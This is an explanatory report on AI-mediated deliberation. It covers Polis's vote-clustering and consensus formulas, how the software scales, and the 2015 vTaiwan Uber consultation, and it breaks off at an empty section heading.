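# Evidence from AI-mediated deliberation experiments on scaling collective decisions

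## What is AI-mediated deliberation, and what does it mean to scale it?

AI-mediated deliberation is a way of reaching collective judgements in which software collects people's views, shares them among participants in some form, and identifies or drafts statements they may agree on. Deliberation means weighing reasons and other people's views before reaching a judgement, which a vote or poll doesn't require. An early example is Polis, a website where participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Colin Megill launched it in 2014 (Revel and Pénigaud, *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, 2025). Newer systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write the statements.

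The software addresses a limit on how many people can deliberate together. If everyone speaks for three minutes, five people can hear one another in 15 minutes, but 5,000 people need 250 hours. Ancient Athens also faced a limit on size. According to Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, about 6,000 citizens fitted on the Pnyx, the hill where the Assembly met, out of a citizenry of 30,000 to 60,000 men. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, guesses that deliberation stops working somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people. Beyond that size, a smaller body, usually an elected one, has to deliberate for everybody else.

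### Polls, votes and mini-publics

A poll records people's existing opinions on options the pollster wrote. A vote settles a question by counting every ballot equally, and anyone can follow the count, but voters don't have to give reasons or listen to them. In deliberation, people give reasons and listen to other people's, and some change their minds.

In practice, groups combine deliberation with voting. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists sequences such as deliberating and then voting, or deliberating, voting and deliberating again. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher the Habermas Machine is named after, wanted formal deliberation to aim at agreement through reasons, but on Landemore's reading he also insisted that it end with a majority decision.

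James Fishkin, a Stanford scholar of communication, designed one such mixture, the Deliberative Poll. Organisers poll a random sample, give its members balanced information and time to argue in small groups, and then poll them again. The second poll estimates what the public would think if it had the same chance to consider the issue. Revel and Pénigaud point out that this is a claim about a hypothetical public, since the actual public has not changed its mind.

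The Deliberative Poll is one kind of mini-public, a small group that organisers draw by lottery to mirror a population. Citizens' assemblies are another, typically with 50 to 200 members who learn about an issue and write recommendations. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of such bodies. Civic Tech Field Guide's *OECD Deliberative Democracy Database* says that to be included, a body must meet for at least one full day, have randomly selected members balanced to resemble the community, and be commissioned by a public authority. Between 1979 and 2023 the OECD counted 716 cases in 28 member countries, with more than 80,000 participants, or a little over 110 per case. Of the 148 cases from 2021 to 2023, 103 were local or regional, and 60 dealt with the environment. Permanent bodies are still rare, but the OECD found 41 in 2023, up from 22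 in 2020.

A hundred or so people can, up to a point, represent millions. Fishkin stresses that the precision of a random sample depends mainly on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. For a yes-or-no question, the 95% margin of error is at most about 0.98/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the sample. With 500 people that comes to 4.4 percentage points, whether they represent a city or the whole world. The formula assumes a truly random draw, and the sample is no longer truly random when some of the people invited decline.

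### Fishkin's trilemma

If 500 people are enough for the statistics, why have 500,000 deliberate? The usual answer starts from Fishkin's trilemma of democratic reform, in which institutions that secure two of three goals tend to lose the third. The goals are political equality (every voice counts the same), participation (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each pairing of equality, participation and deliberation. A national election has equality and participation, but voters have little incentive to study the issues. An online forum has participation and some deliberation, but organised interests or people with better access come to dominate it. A Deliberative Poll has equality and deliberation, but leaves out nearly the whole population.

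Fishkin is fairly relaxed about people being left out of a deliberation if the sample is good, but the philosopher Cristina Lafont is not. Landemore quotes her as saying that there can be "no democratization without mass participation". To reconstruct her worry, suppose an assembly starts out sharing the public's view, hears evidence for several weekends and reverses itself. Its members know why they changed their minds, but their neighbours, who were not in the room, get a recommendation they disagree with and reasons they never had occasion to weigh. A bigger sample would not help, because the objection is not about sampling error.

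Athens handled the tension by having a second institution review the Assembly's decisions. Fishkin writes that after 402 BC, a decree of the Assembly could become law only after a panel of citizens, drawn by lot, had spent a day hearing the arguments on both sides and approved it by majority.

Supporters of AI-mediated deliberation think software might ease the trilemma by making each additional participant cheap. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, describe the present choice as "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many". They identify three jobs that software could take over from paid staff: prompting people to reflect before they post, sorting and summarising thousands of contributions, and moderating. The cost of adding a participant would then be a computing cost, and they say the price of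 computing of a given quality has been falling about tenfold a year. Tessler and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes builders of the Habermas Machine, ask whether everyone could be included. However, their experiments used groups of at most five, and they warn that a system scaled up to please a large crowd might produce short, bland statements.

Both groups are advocates, and the cost argument leaves out the effort required of participants. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI agents that deliberate on a person's behalf, identifies human attention as the remaining limit, because an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions but participants still have to read, write and come back. Someone who reads thirty statements chosen by software in a consultation of 5,000 has seen 0.6% of what the others wrote. In a group of that size, people see only a selection or summary of the others'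 views, so the quality of the deliberation depends heavily on how the software selects and summarises.

Landemore's more basic objection is that if people merely write down their opinions and an AI merges them, the result is a very detailed snapshot of opinion, without the exchange of reasons that is supposed to make a law legitimate. This objection is weaker against systems in which participants read a draft, criticise it and see a revision, but it still applies to the Habermas Machine, because its participants never address one another directly. In the published version of *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, Landemore answers the title question with "a qualified yes".

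Others doubt the whole enterprise. *AI-enabled deliberative democracy* (2022), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing officials by lottery, traces the promise of mass discussion through technology back at least to the arrival of radio. That history is a good reason to start out sceptical, but trials are needed to show whether this particular technology works. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, sees the weak point in democratic institutions, which do not yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

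### Four meanings of "consensus"

Almost every study in this field reports that people reached agreement, but "agreement" can refer to at least four different results. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 70 drivers and 30 cyclists are arguing about a dangerous junction.

| Statement | Drivers in favour (of 70) | Cyclists in favour (of 30) | Total | Kind of consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The junction should be safer." | 70 | 30 | 100 | Unanimity |
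| "Widen the road." | 70 | 2 | 72 | Majority support |
| "Lower the speed limit." | 40 | 21 | 61 | Support in every opinion group |
| "We agree that the junction is dangerous and disagree about whether cars should lose space." | 66 | 29 | 95 | Acceptance of a text as a fair summary of disagreement |

Widening the road is more popular than lowering the speed limit, but only lowering the speed limit has majority support on both sides. The statement with unanimous support doesn't commit the town to anything. The last one doesn't either, although it may be the most useful of the four to a council deciding what to put to a vote.

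Polis and Remesh, a similar commercial platform, look for statements with support in every opinion group, meaning every cluster of participants who voted alike. This is called bridging. Neither method has a formal guarantee about its results, according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), and bridging can favor a statement with less overall support. In an example from Revel and Pénigaud, 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. The second bridges better because its lowest support in either party is 30%, compared with 10% for the first. But if the parties are the same size, the second has 32.5% support overall and the first has 45%.

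The Habermas Machine aims at something closer to the last row of the table, or at a mixture of the rows. Its builders call the target "common ground", a term from linguistics for what people accept for the sake of a conversation without necessarily believing it. Tessler and colleagues say that a statement of common ground can set out shared values, or can describe where the group agrees and where it disagrees. They also mention "meta-consensus", where people dislike an outcome but accept it because the process was fair. A figure such as "80% endorsed the AI's statement" is therefore hard to interpret without reading the statement, because those people may have agreed on a policy or only that the AI described their disagreement accurately.

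### Three senses of scale

"Scaling" deliberation is just as ambiguous. It can mean more participants, a more varied population, or weightier decisions.

Scaling to more participants means putting more people in the same deliberation, which is easy to confuse with having more people in a study. Tessler and colleagues report that 2,110 people in the United Kingdom took part in training the Habermas Machine, but they did so in many small groups. The total therefore doesn't show how the system would handle 2,110 people in one deliberation.

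Scaling to a more varied population means including people who differ more in language, country, culture or loyalty. This makes it harder for the software to understand what people mean. The Habermas Machine has to predict how each participant would rank drafts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or in other languages. If so, the system would represent some members of a mixed group worse than others, even in a group of five.

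Weightier decisions have more at stake and are harder to undo, which changes how participants behave. Somebody who concedes a point about the voting age in an online experiment loses nothing by it, and Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would still take part in good faith or state their opinions sincerely if the political stakes were real. Weighty decisions also usually require agreement on specific, prescriptive statements. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), the organisers' account of a dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, reports that people on different sides agree more readily on anodyne or abstract ones.

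Evidence that AI-mediated deliberation scales in one sense is not evidence that it scales in another. Consulting a million residents about park benches shows that the software can handle the load, but not that it could help mediate a peace treaty. If ten delegates also settled a treaty text with an AI's help, the two results together still would not show that a million people could write a treaty.

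### Species-level choices

The most demanding case is a species-level choice, meaning a decision about humanity's long-run direction that affects nearly everyone and is hard to reverse. Examples include how fast to build AI systems that surpass people and whether to permit heritable changes to the human genome, which would affect people not yet born. A national pension reform does not qualify, even if it affects millions, because the next parliament can repeal it.

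A species-level choice is large in all three senses of scale, since it involves billions of people and every language and political tradition, and may allow no second attempt. Mini-publics with a worldwide remit already exist. *Citizens' assemblies worldwide*, a list kept by Mehr Demokratie, a German campaign for citizen participation, includes global assemblies on climate change, food systems and the ocean. Their existence doesn't show whether software could help such bodies make species-level decisions. Revel and Pénigaud oppose giving AI-generated judgements binding force and would use them as a compass instead.

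### The main bodies of evidence

Most of what anyone knows about these methods comes from four places:

- **Polis consultations.** Governments and civic groups have run these for about a decade, most famously in Taiwan on the regulation of Uber.
- **The Habermas Machine.** In Google DeepMind's experiments with people in the United Kingdom, a language model drafted statements for small groups, and participants preferred them to those of human mediators.
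- **Collective Constitutional AI.** Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for an AI model, and then trained a model on the result.
- **OpenAI's democratic-input grants.** The maker of ChatGPT paid ten outside teams to try out ways for the public to help set rules for AI.

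## How does Polis find agreement among thousands of people?

Polis finds agreement by comparing people's votes on statements. It doesn't analyse the text, so it handles statements in Chinese exactly as it handles statements in English. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the method in detail in *Polis*. They all worked for the organisations behind the tool, so their paper is a better guide to the design than to the results. Gelauff (2026) provides an independent check in *It Takes Three to Converse*, having read the source code and analysed the votes from 119 Polis consultations, which users call "conversations".

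### Statements, votes and no replies

A conversation begins with a question and, usually, some opening statements by the organiser. The median organiser in Gelauff's sample wrote 23. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also write their own statements of up to 140 characters. The organiser can remove statements, or choose a strict setting under which no submission appears until a moderator approves it. About half of the organisers chose the strict setting.

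Polis users can't reply to statements. Small and colleagues argue that threads let individuals drag a conversation off topic. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, adds in its *FAQ* that trolls can't provoke anyone directly if there are no replies. The mathematics also depends on having no replies. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), a linguistic anthropologist's study of how the developers talk about democracy, quotes a 2016 blog post in which Colin Megill wrote that removing replies "gets you a matrix". Megill has also argued that more people will vote than write because voting takes far less effort. Gelauff's figures are consistent with this, since only 15.8% of participants submitted a statement.

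The drawback is that participants can't ask what somebody meant or give a reason to the person they disagree with. A resident who wants a lower speed limit only outside the school can't attach that condition to "Lower the speed limit". They have to vote on the statement as written, or pass, and submit the narrower version separately.

### From votes to a map

Polis stores the votes in a table, the vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each empty cell with the average of the votes in its column. If six people agree with "Lower the speed limit", two disagree and two pass, the average is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4, so everyone who hasn't voted on it gets 0.4.

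With 100 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. To draw a map, Polis uses principal components analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which the points differ most, then a second direction at right angles to it. These directions become the map's axes.

PCA starts by subtracting each column's average from every entry in the column. The filled-in 0.4 becomes 0, so it has no effect on where a person lands. An agree vote becomes 0.6 and a disagree vote −1.4. A pass becomes −0.4, so passing on a popular statement moves a person slightly towards its opponents, whatever their reason for passing.

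The map leaves out much of the variation in how people vote. In Taiwan's consultation on Uber, its two axes captured about 28% of the variance, according to Polis's developers. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, also notes that PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data.

People who cast few votes have mostly zeros in their row, so they end up near the centre and look like moderates. Polis therefore drops anyone with fewer than seven votes, a threshold that Small and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary, although Gelauff found that the software keeps people who have voted on every available statement. It then multiplies each remaining participant's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as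 before. The developers describe their treatment of missing votes as "somewhat ad hoc".

The seven-vote rule can exclude many people. At least a quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and only about 8.5% came back for another.

### Sorting people into opinion groups

Polis then uses K-means to look for opinion groups on the map. The software places a chosen number of centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats until the centres settle. It first does this with 100 centres, mainly to save computing, and then sorts the 100 small clusters into two to five groups.

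Polis uses the silhouette score to choose a number of groups between two and five. For each point, *a* is the average distance to the other members of its own group, and *b* is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Polis adopts a new number of groups only after it scores best four times in a row, so that the display doesn't change with every few votes.

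Polis only tries two to five groups, so it can't report a single group, even when the public has no real camps. Gelauff found that it reported exactly two groups in 85 of 114 conversations. According to Grossi, K-means can also put people in a group whose centre is far from them. They then appear in the report as members of a camp whose typical views they don't hold.

The grouping also depends on earlier calculations, because votes arrive continuously and Polis starts each new calculation from the previous result. Gelauff applied the same rules to the final votes of 112 conversations without using earlier results, and the number of groups changed in 42 of them, usually increasing. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recomputed numbers are more correct, but the differences matter because organisers, journalists and researchers often lead with the number of groups as if it were a fact about the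 public.

### Scoring agreement

Once there are groups, Polis estimates how likely a member of each one is to agree with a statement:

*P* = (1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group)

The added 1 and 2 keep small numbers of votes from producing extreme results. With no votes, *P* is ½. If two people have voted and both agreed, *P* is ¾ instead of 1. Passes count in the denominator, so they lower *P* as much as disagree votes do.

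Two measures use this estimate. Representativeness tells an organiser which statements set a group apart. It is the *P* of the group divided by the *P* of everyone outside it:

*R* = *P*(in the group) / *P*(outside the group)

Polis calculates *R* for disagreement in the same way. To choose which statements to display for each group, it multiplies *R* by a statistic that increases with the strength of the evidence for a real difference, so a big gap based on a few votes isn't enough for a statement to be chosen.

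Group-aware consensus does the opposite job and looks for what the groups share. It is the product of the *P* values for agreement across all the groups:

Group-aware consensus = *P*(group 1) × *P*(group 2) × …

Take a conversation with two groups, one of 80 voters and one of 20, in which everybody votes on statements X and Y.

| | Statement X | Statement Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agree votes, larger group | 76 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
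| Agree votes, smaller group | 4 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Overall agreement | 80% | 75% |
| *P*, larger group | 77/82 = 0.94 | 61/82 = 0.74 |
| *P*, smaller group | 5/22 = 0.23 | 16/22 = 0.73 |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.21 | 0.54 |

X has more support overall, but Y ranks far above it because most of the smaller group rejects X. X is still useful for describing the larger group. Its representativeness there is 0.94/0.23, or about 4, while Y's is about 1, so knowing that someone agrees with Y barely helps predict which group they belong to.

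Small and colleagues present this measure as protection against the tyranny of the majority. In the example, it does protect the smaller group, which has as much influence on the score as the larger group despite having a quarter as many members. Whether that is fair depends on whether the groups are real, and the score is sensitive to how the software divides participants into groups.

Another statement, Z, wins 64 of the 80 and 13 of the 20. With two groups it scores 0.50 and ranks behind Y. Now suppose the software splits the larger group into two groups of 40, with Y's 60 supporters there divided into 40 and 20 and Z's 64 divided evenly. Y falls to 0.35 and Z to 0.39, so Z now ranks ahead, although nobody has changed a vote. This is why Gelauff's 42 conversations matter. An organiser who reports top consensus statements should check whether the same statements stay on top when the number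 of groups changes. Scores from conversations with different numbers of groups aren't comparable either, since multiplying more fractions gives a smaller result.

### Choosing the next statement

Participants can't browse the statements. Polis picks the next one at random, with weights that make some statements more likely than others. Small and colleagues give the weight as:

Priority = [*P*(agree) × (1 − *P*(pass)) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 2^(3 − *N*/5))]²

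Here *P* covers all participants, and *N* is the number of votes the statement has received. *E*, the statement's extremity, is the distance from the centre of the map to an imaginary person whose only vote was to agree with it. Statements that split people have a high *E*. The chance that a person sees a given statement next is its priority divided by the total priority of all the statements they can still vote on.

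The last factor raises the priority of new statements. It is 9 for a statement with no votes, 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen. Gelauff calculates that the whole formula gives a new statement roughly ten times the priority of one with twenty evenly divided votes.

The order favors both divisive statements, through *E*, and popular ones, through *P*(agree). In its FAQ, the Computational Democracy Project describes the order as based on divisiveness, because statements on which everyone agrees do little to sort people into groups. But the effect of *P*(agree) can be very large. Gelauff compares two statements with the same extremity and ten votes each, one that everybody supports and one that everybody rejects. The supported one has 121 times the priority, and after thirty votes the ratio is 961. A proposal that all sides reject is also a kind of common ground that a council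 would want to know about, but few participants will see it after the first votes go against it.

Early passes can also cause a statement to be shown to fewer people. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions an ongoing discussion about whether this penalises expert contributions, which people may pass on because of the technical language.

Polis did not use the formula before January 2018, and a bug disabled it between March 2025 and July 2026. In both periods, every statement had an equal chance of being shown. Gelauff suggests treating the bug as a natural experiment, using conversations from that period to estimate how much of the agreement on Polis comes from the order in which people see statements.

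### Is it consensus?

If most people in every group click "agree" on the same sentence, they agree on that sentence, but people dispute how much more the word "consensus" implies.

Connor argues that Polis's developers have changed the meaning of consensus from something people achieve by talking to a pattern that a computer finds in votes on separate statements. Small, one of the developers, has described common ground as already there but hidden by political manoeuvring. Connor sees conflict over power and money as part of what democracy is for, and argues that a method that filters it out gives an "illusion of consensus".

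Connor's most concrete evidence is an email from Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city. The association tried Polis once and dropped it. He wrote that the software identified consensus even though there were "no substantive connections between the statements". He thinks consensus requires people to talk in person. Connor notes that disappointment with the results was not the association's only reason for dropping Polis, because it also had data protection concerns about using an American tool. One trial by one association is weak evidence, and Connor says she found no other public criticism like it.

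She also describes the calculation loosely, as picking the statements with the most agree votes in each group. That is closer to how Polis picks representative statements. Group-aware consensus has the stricter requirement of support in all the groups at once.

Still, a better description of the formula doesn't answer de la Rive Box's point that popular statements may not fit together. Suppose a street is too narrow for everything people want, and residents vote on "Add a bus lane", "Keep every parking space" and "Keep the pavements as wide as they are". Each resident supports two of the statements and rejects the other, and every group splits evenly over which one to reject. Every statement then has two-thirds support in every group, but nobody supports all three. Polis doesn't score whether popular statements fit together, so a list of them isn't a plan that anyone has agreed to.

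Agreement is common on Polis, so finding a few widely supported statements is weak evidence that a divided public has come together. The Computational Democracy Project says in its FAQ that a conversation could in theory split 50–50 on every statement, but that this never seems to happen. In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. Organisers' opening statements won a majority 70.1% of the time, against 84.2% for participants' statements that passed moderation. Some of this may reflect real common ground, but moderation and the priority formula also push the figures up. The statements that moderators rejected had drawn 9.3 percentage points less agreement than comparable ones. Gelauff couldn't separate these causes.

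Polis users also deliberate little. The median first session in Gelauff's data lasted about four minutes and included 28 votes. People took 10.1% longer to vote when they were in the minority, which might be a sign of reflection, but the difference came from brief hesitations and disappeared among longer pauses. The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* quotes the writer Tom Atlee, who describes participants looking at the emerging map and responding with statements that become more specific and practical over time. That would be closer to deliberation, but it requires people to come back, and fewer than one in ten demonstrably did. The true share could be higher, since Polis counts a returning person as new if their browser has lost its cookie.

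The developers did not respond when Connor contacted them, but their publications contain a reply. Small and colleagues call the output an "emergent map" for later processes to use. Megill (2023) described Polis in a slide presentation as "input to deliberative processes". According to the Computational Democracy Project, vTaiwan, the Taiwanese process that dealt with Uber, used Polis in its "reflection" phase, which came before a phase for developing ideas. Barry, in *Integrating Polis with Citizens Assemblies*, gives organisers six strategies for combining the tool with in-person discussion.

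This is a good answer when another stage follows. An unconnected list of popular statements is a reasonable agenda for a citizens' assembly, whose members can work out which of them conflict. The answer is weaker when the process ends with the report, because the result is then a poll in which participants wrote many of the questions. The developers could also be more consistent, since the page where Atlee describes handing the results to a dialogue also includes his claim that Polis "can realize consensus around a controversial question".

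Polis may not be the best tool available even for mapping opinion. Gelauff describes a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which a nationally representative sample saw summaries made by different methods. People felt better represented by a summary from a social choice algorithm, which combines individual preferences under an explicit rule, than by the one from Polis.

### Language models and Polis 2.0

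None of these steps needs a language model. Polis's developers at the Computational Democracy Project began testing one with Anthropic in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). They tried using Anthropic's Claude to help facilitate and moderate conversations and summarise the results, and found the summaries especially promising.

Connor re-examined one of these pilots, which used a 2018 conversation where residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, had said what should change in their area. Claude sorted the statements into topics and summarised them. The researchers then asked it to use its summaries to write new statements that were likely to win consensus. One of the six results included the line "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community", and the others were about as general.

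The residents' own most popular statements were much more specific. They voted 656 to 20 that officials should consider the effect of new developments on traffic, and 509 to 23 that officials connected to a project should abstain from voting on it. Five of the top ten statements were about internet or cable services. Connor objects that Claude's versions smoothed over all of these conflicts and made a vague "we" responsible for change, whereas residents had made demands of their local government.

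Nobody asked the residents to vote on Claude's statements, and six statements by a 2023 model are a small sample for judging current models. Part of the problem was also the procedure, because the summary Claude worked from had already left out the street names and the companies, so a better writer would have lacked them too. The Bowling Green list also counts against Connor's wider case, because it shows that votes alone can bring out specific and politically awkward demands.

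The researchers insisted that models shouldn't replace human participants, and that people should know when a conversation includes machine-written statements. But those statements would look the same on screen as everyone else's. Megill's 2023 slides list further uses for models, including topic analysis, summaries, vote prediction, consensus prediction and simulation. Vote prediction would change the method most. At present, statements a person hasn't voted on don't affect their position on the map. Predicted votes would, so a person could end up in an opinion group partly because of votes they never cast.

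Published descriptions conflict on how far Polis uses language models. Accounts of Polis 2.0, a newer version of the platform, describe language models sorting statements by topic and summarising results. But Connor, in an article accepted in July 2026, writes that Polis does not currently use them, and the FAQ still says "No" to the question of whether Polis uses natural language processing. These sources may be describing different parts of the system. Models can sort statements and draft reports alongside an engine that uses only votes, and the source code that Gelauff examined still computes the opinion groups from votes alone. If so, the consensus scores still come from participants' votes, but a model may have written the summary that officials read. Organisers can check such a summary against the vote counts, which Polis lets them export.

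## Have governments acted on what these platforms found?

In the best-known Polis case, which was about Uber, Taiwan's government adopted some of what participants wanted. Most of the evidence about later cases comes from the people who ran them, and they rarely name a specific decision that put into effect what participants agreed on.

A government can also do what a consultation recommended without having been influenced by it. For example, a council that has already ordered the signs for a lower speed limit will lower the limit whatever residents say. Nobody can rerun events without the consultation, but looking at what the government was doing before anyone voted can help in judging whether the consultation had any influence.

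### From the Sunflower movement to vTaiwan

In 2014 protesters in Taiwan, who became known as the Sunflower movement, occupied the parliament building. They objected to the government's lack of openness, above all about trade with China. The premier had resigned by the end of the year, and according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, his successor wanted to reinvent policy-making.

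The government turned to g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a network of volunteer programmers who had been building unofficial versions of government websites since 2012. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, describe how a minister, Jaclyn Tsai, took a prototype to one of g0v's hackathons. Volunteers there helped turn it into vTaiwan, a process for consulting the public on new rules, mostly about digital matters. *vtaiwan public participation methods* (2016) divides the process into four stages:

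1. Organisers send out a Polis conversation through Facebook advertisements and stakeholders' networks.
2. Scholars and officials respond to the issues it raises in a public meeting, which the organisers broadcast.
3. Stakeholders meet in person. Government and civil society facilitate the meeting together, and other people follow it online.
4. The government commits itself to the points of consensus, or explains point by point why it can't yet carry them out.

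The fourth stage of vTaiwan left the decision with the government. The results were never binding, because a ministry could reject every point as long as it gave its reasons. But refusing became more awkward, since officials had to do it in public and in detail.

A three-month vTaiwan consultation on a new legal form for small companies began in February 2015, before the Uber case, which the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* calls the first test of the process. About 2,000 people watched the livestream, about 200 suggestions came in, and about 20 people contributed face to face. Headline figures for vTaiwan often don't separate these three very different kinds of participation.

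### The Uber conversation of 2015

Uber arrived in Taiwan in 2013 and registered as a technology company, but the Ministry of Transportation and Communications considered it a transport company that had to obey taxi law. In 2015 the ministries of transportation, economic affairs and finance asked vTaiwan to take up the case, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023).

A moderator entered ten opening statements on 30 June. Three let people identify themselves as Uber customers, Uber drivers or taxi drivers. Others proposed, for example, that Uber drivers have insurance, that Uber pay tax where it operates, and that the ministry crack down on unlicensed taxis. Voting officially began on 15 July, and the conversation ran for about a month.

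The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers through their associations and networks, and other people through Facebook posts, some of them paid. They stopped recruiting when they thought they had enough participants to gauge public sentiment. Small and colleagues compare the turnout with an opinion poll's, but the two are similar only in size, because these participants volunteered and were not selected by pollsters.

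Polis identified two opinion groups, one in favour of Uber and similar services and one against them. Opponents worried about public safety, weak regulation and unfair competition with taxis. Supporters thought Uber offered better service and already faced enough regulation. But both groups supported compulsory liability insurance, fair rules, flexible work for drivers and making safety a priority. They also agreed that ordinary taxis varied in quality. One of the most popular statements was that the government should respond to Uber by improving how it evaluated and supervised taxis, so that taxi passengers would get the same quality of service.

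Whether people agreed often depended on the wording. Opponents of Uber rejected a statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but didn't dispute that taxi service could improve. Supporters and opponents disagreed about whether Uber faced enough regulation, but both wanted regulation to be fair. Some of this agreement was easy to reach, since hardly anyone is against fairness. Insurance is different because it is a specific duty that costs someone money and that a government can enforce.

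Small and colleagues use the insurance result as an example of consensus that emerged from participants, and say that Polis gives participants more power to set the agenda. But the moderator had proposed insurance for Uber drivers before the first participant arrived. Participants didn't have to come up with the idea, but they usefully showed that it had support on both sides.

A similar problem affects the idea that each side learned to write statements the other could accept. According to *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, a set of notes on the case, one group began with a harsher statement, which had 75% support, and a week later had "toned down" its position. The new statement, with 87% support, was that the ministry should actively outlaw unlicensed passenger vehicles. This looks like one of the moderator's ten opening statements. If it is, voters had moved an existing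 statement up the list, and nobody in the group had written a softer one.

The priority formula can't have inflated agreement about Uber, because Polis adopted it later. Moderation might have, since moderators removed about half of the nearly 200 statements that participants and organisers submitted, judging them unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The developers say they advised removing more statements then than they do now.

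Moats and Tseng describe one case in which several participants wrote long comments demanding that the government simply enforce the law against Uber. A moderator deleted four of them but kept a shorter one, which the moderator had probably written as a replacement. It received more disagree votes than any other statement in the conversation. The shorter version combined two claims, that the government should suspend Uber's business and that citizens didn't need to give their opinions. Someone who wanted Uber suspended but was glad to be asked had good reason to vote against it, so the votes don't show how many participants opposed suspension.

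### How many people took part?

Published counts of participants in the Uber conversation range from about 1,200 to nearly 5,000. Polis's open data resolve most of the disagreement. In a Georgetown University student paper, *How Consensus can be Involved through Innovating Voting Mechanism?*, Chuang and Zhou (2022) found 1,921 participants in the vote file. An earlier project note, *How is consensus built and evolved through a voting mechanism?*, gives much larger totals, copied from the online Polis report.

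| Participants | Source | What the figure appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| 4,844 | The online Polis report, as the project note gives it | Probably everyone the system registered, including people who hardly voted |
| 3,000 | Shareable | Unclear |
| 1,921 | The open data, as Chuang and Zhou read them | Everyone in the file of votes |
| 1,737 | Moats and Tseng | Participants in data from the month of the consultation |
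| 1,238 | Small and colleagues | People who cast at least seven votes |

The count of 4,844 people comes with 51,258 votes, and Moats and Tseng's count of 1,737 comes with 47,539. The larger count adds 3,107 people but only 3,719 votes, or about 1.2 per extra person. Whatever explains the difference, the extra people cast about 7% of the votes.

The best estimate is that about 1,900 people voted. Between 1,238 and 1,296 of them, depending on who did the filtering, voted often enough for Polis to place them in an opinion group. So the two groups that made the case famous leave out about a third of the voters.

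### Did the software create the two camps?

Moats and Tseng, both at the University of Helsinki, argue that the split into a pro-Uber and an anti-Uber camp may not have been justified. A data scientist at Polis had recalculated the opinion groups for each of the 30 days. There were four groups on the first day of official voting, three on the second, and two from the third day onwards.

The researchers then drew networks linking participants to the statements they had agreed with, and read the statements. Many members of the "anti-Uber" group liked Uber's prices and flexible work, and might have accepted the company if it adapted to the law. Many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted compulsory insurance and compliance with local rules. Moats and Tseng think "against legalising Uber in its present form" would describe the opponents better than "anti-Uber".

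Moats and Tseng also suspect that the display made the division worse. Statements that simply praised or attacked Uber as a company became more common after the number of groups fell to two. Participants who saw themselves on a map with two camps may have started writing for their side. But Moats and Tseng say it's impossible to know whether the software caused the change or detected a division that was already forming.

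The daily groups were recalculated later, which weakens the timing as evidence. Gelauff found that recalculating the groups in a Polis conversation often changes how many there are, so participants might have seen a different number of groups on a given day. The networks also leave out disagree votes, which Moats and Tseng acknowledge could hide some of the polarisation.

Small and colleagues' strongest evidence for two camps is that the first axis of the map, which separates supporters of Uber from opponents, captured 22% of the variance in votes, while the second captured 6.2%. This shows that people differed mainly in their attitudes to Uber, but not that they formed two separate groups. Height also varies along a single line, with no gap between tall and short people. Moats and Tseng point out that the developers' own plot looks like one long spectrum that the software has coloured in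 two halves.

The organisers' question may have divided people as much as the software did. It asked whether UberX, Uber's cheaper service, needed to obey the same laws as taxi and car rental companies, which encourages a yes-or-no answer. Polis's developers advise against narrow questions because such questions produce conversations that lack dimensions.

The number of groups affected the regulations less than critics suggest. If 95% of participants support a statement, and all the dissenters belong to a group containing only a fifth of the participants, three-quarters of that group still agree. Proposals with support that broad rank near the top however the software divides people. The two camps matter more for how officials and journalists describe the public, because "half for, half against" leaves out the many people who wanted Uber to stay under stricter rules.

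Moats and Tseng suggest that Polis could always look for at least three groups, but that would replace one arbitrary minimum with another. They also propose that the software take some account of what the statements mean as well as the votes. This addresses the problem more directly, although Polis's analysis would then no longer be independent of language.

### What the government, Uber and the taxi trade did

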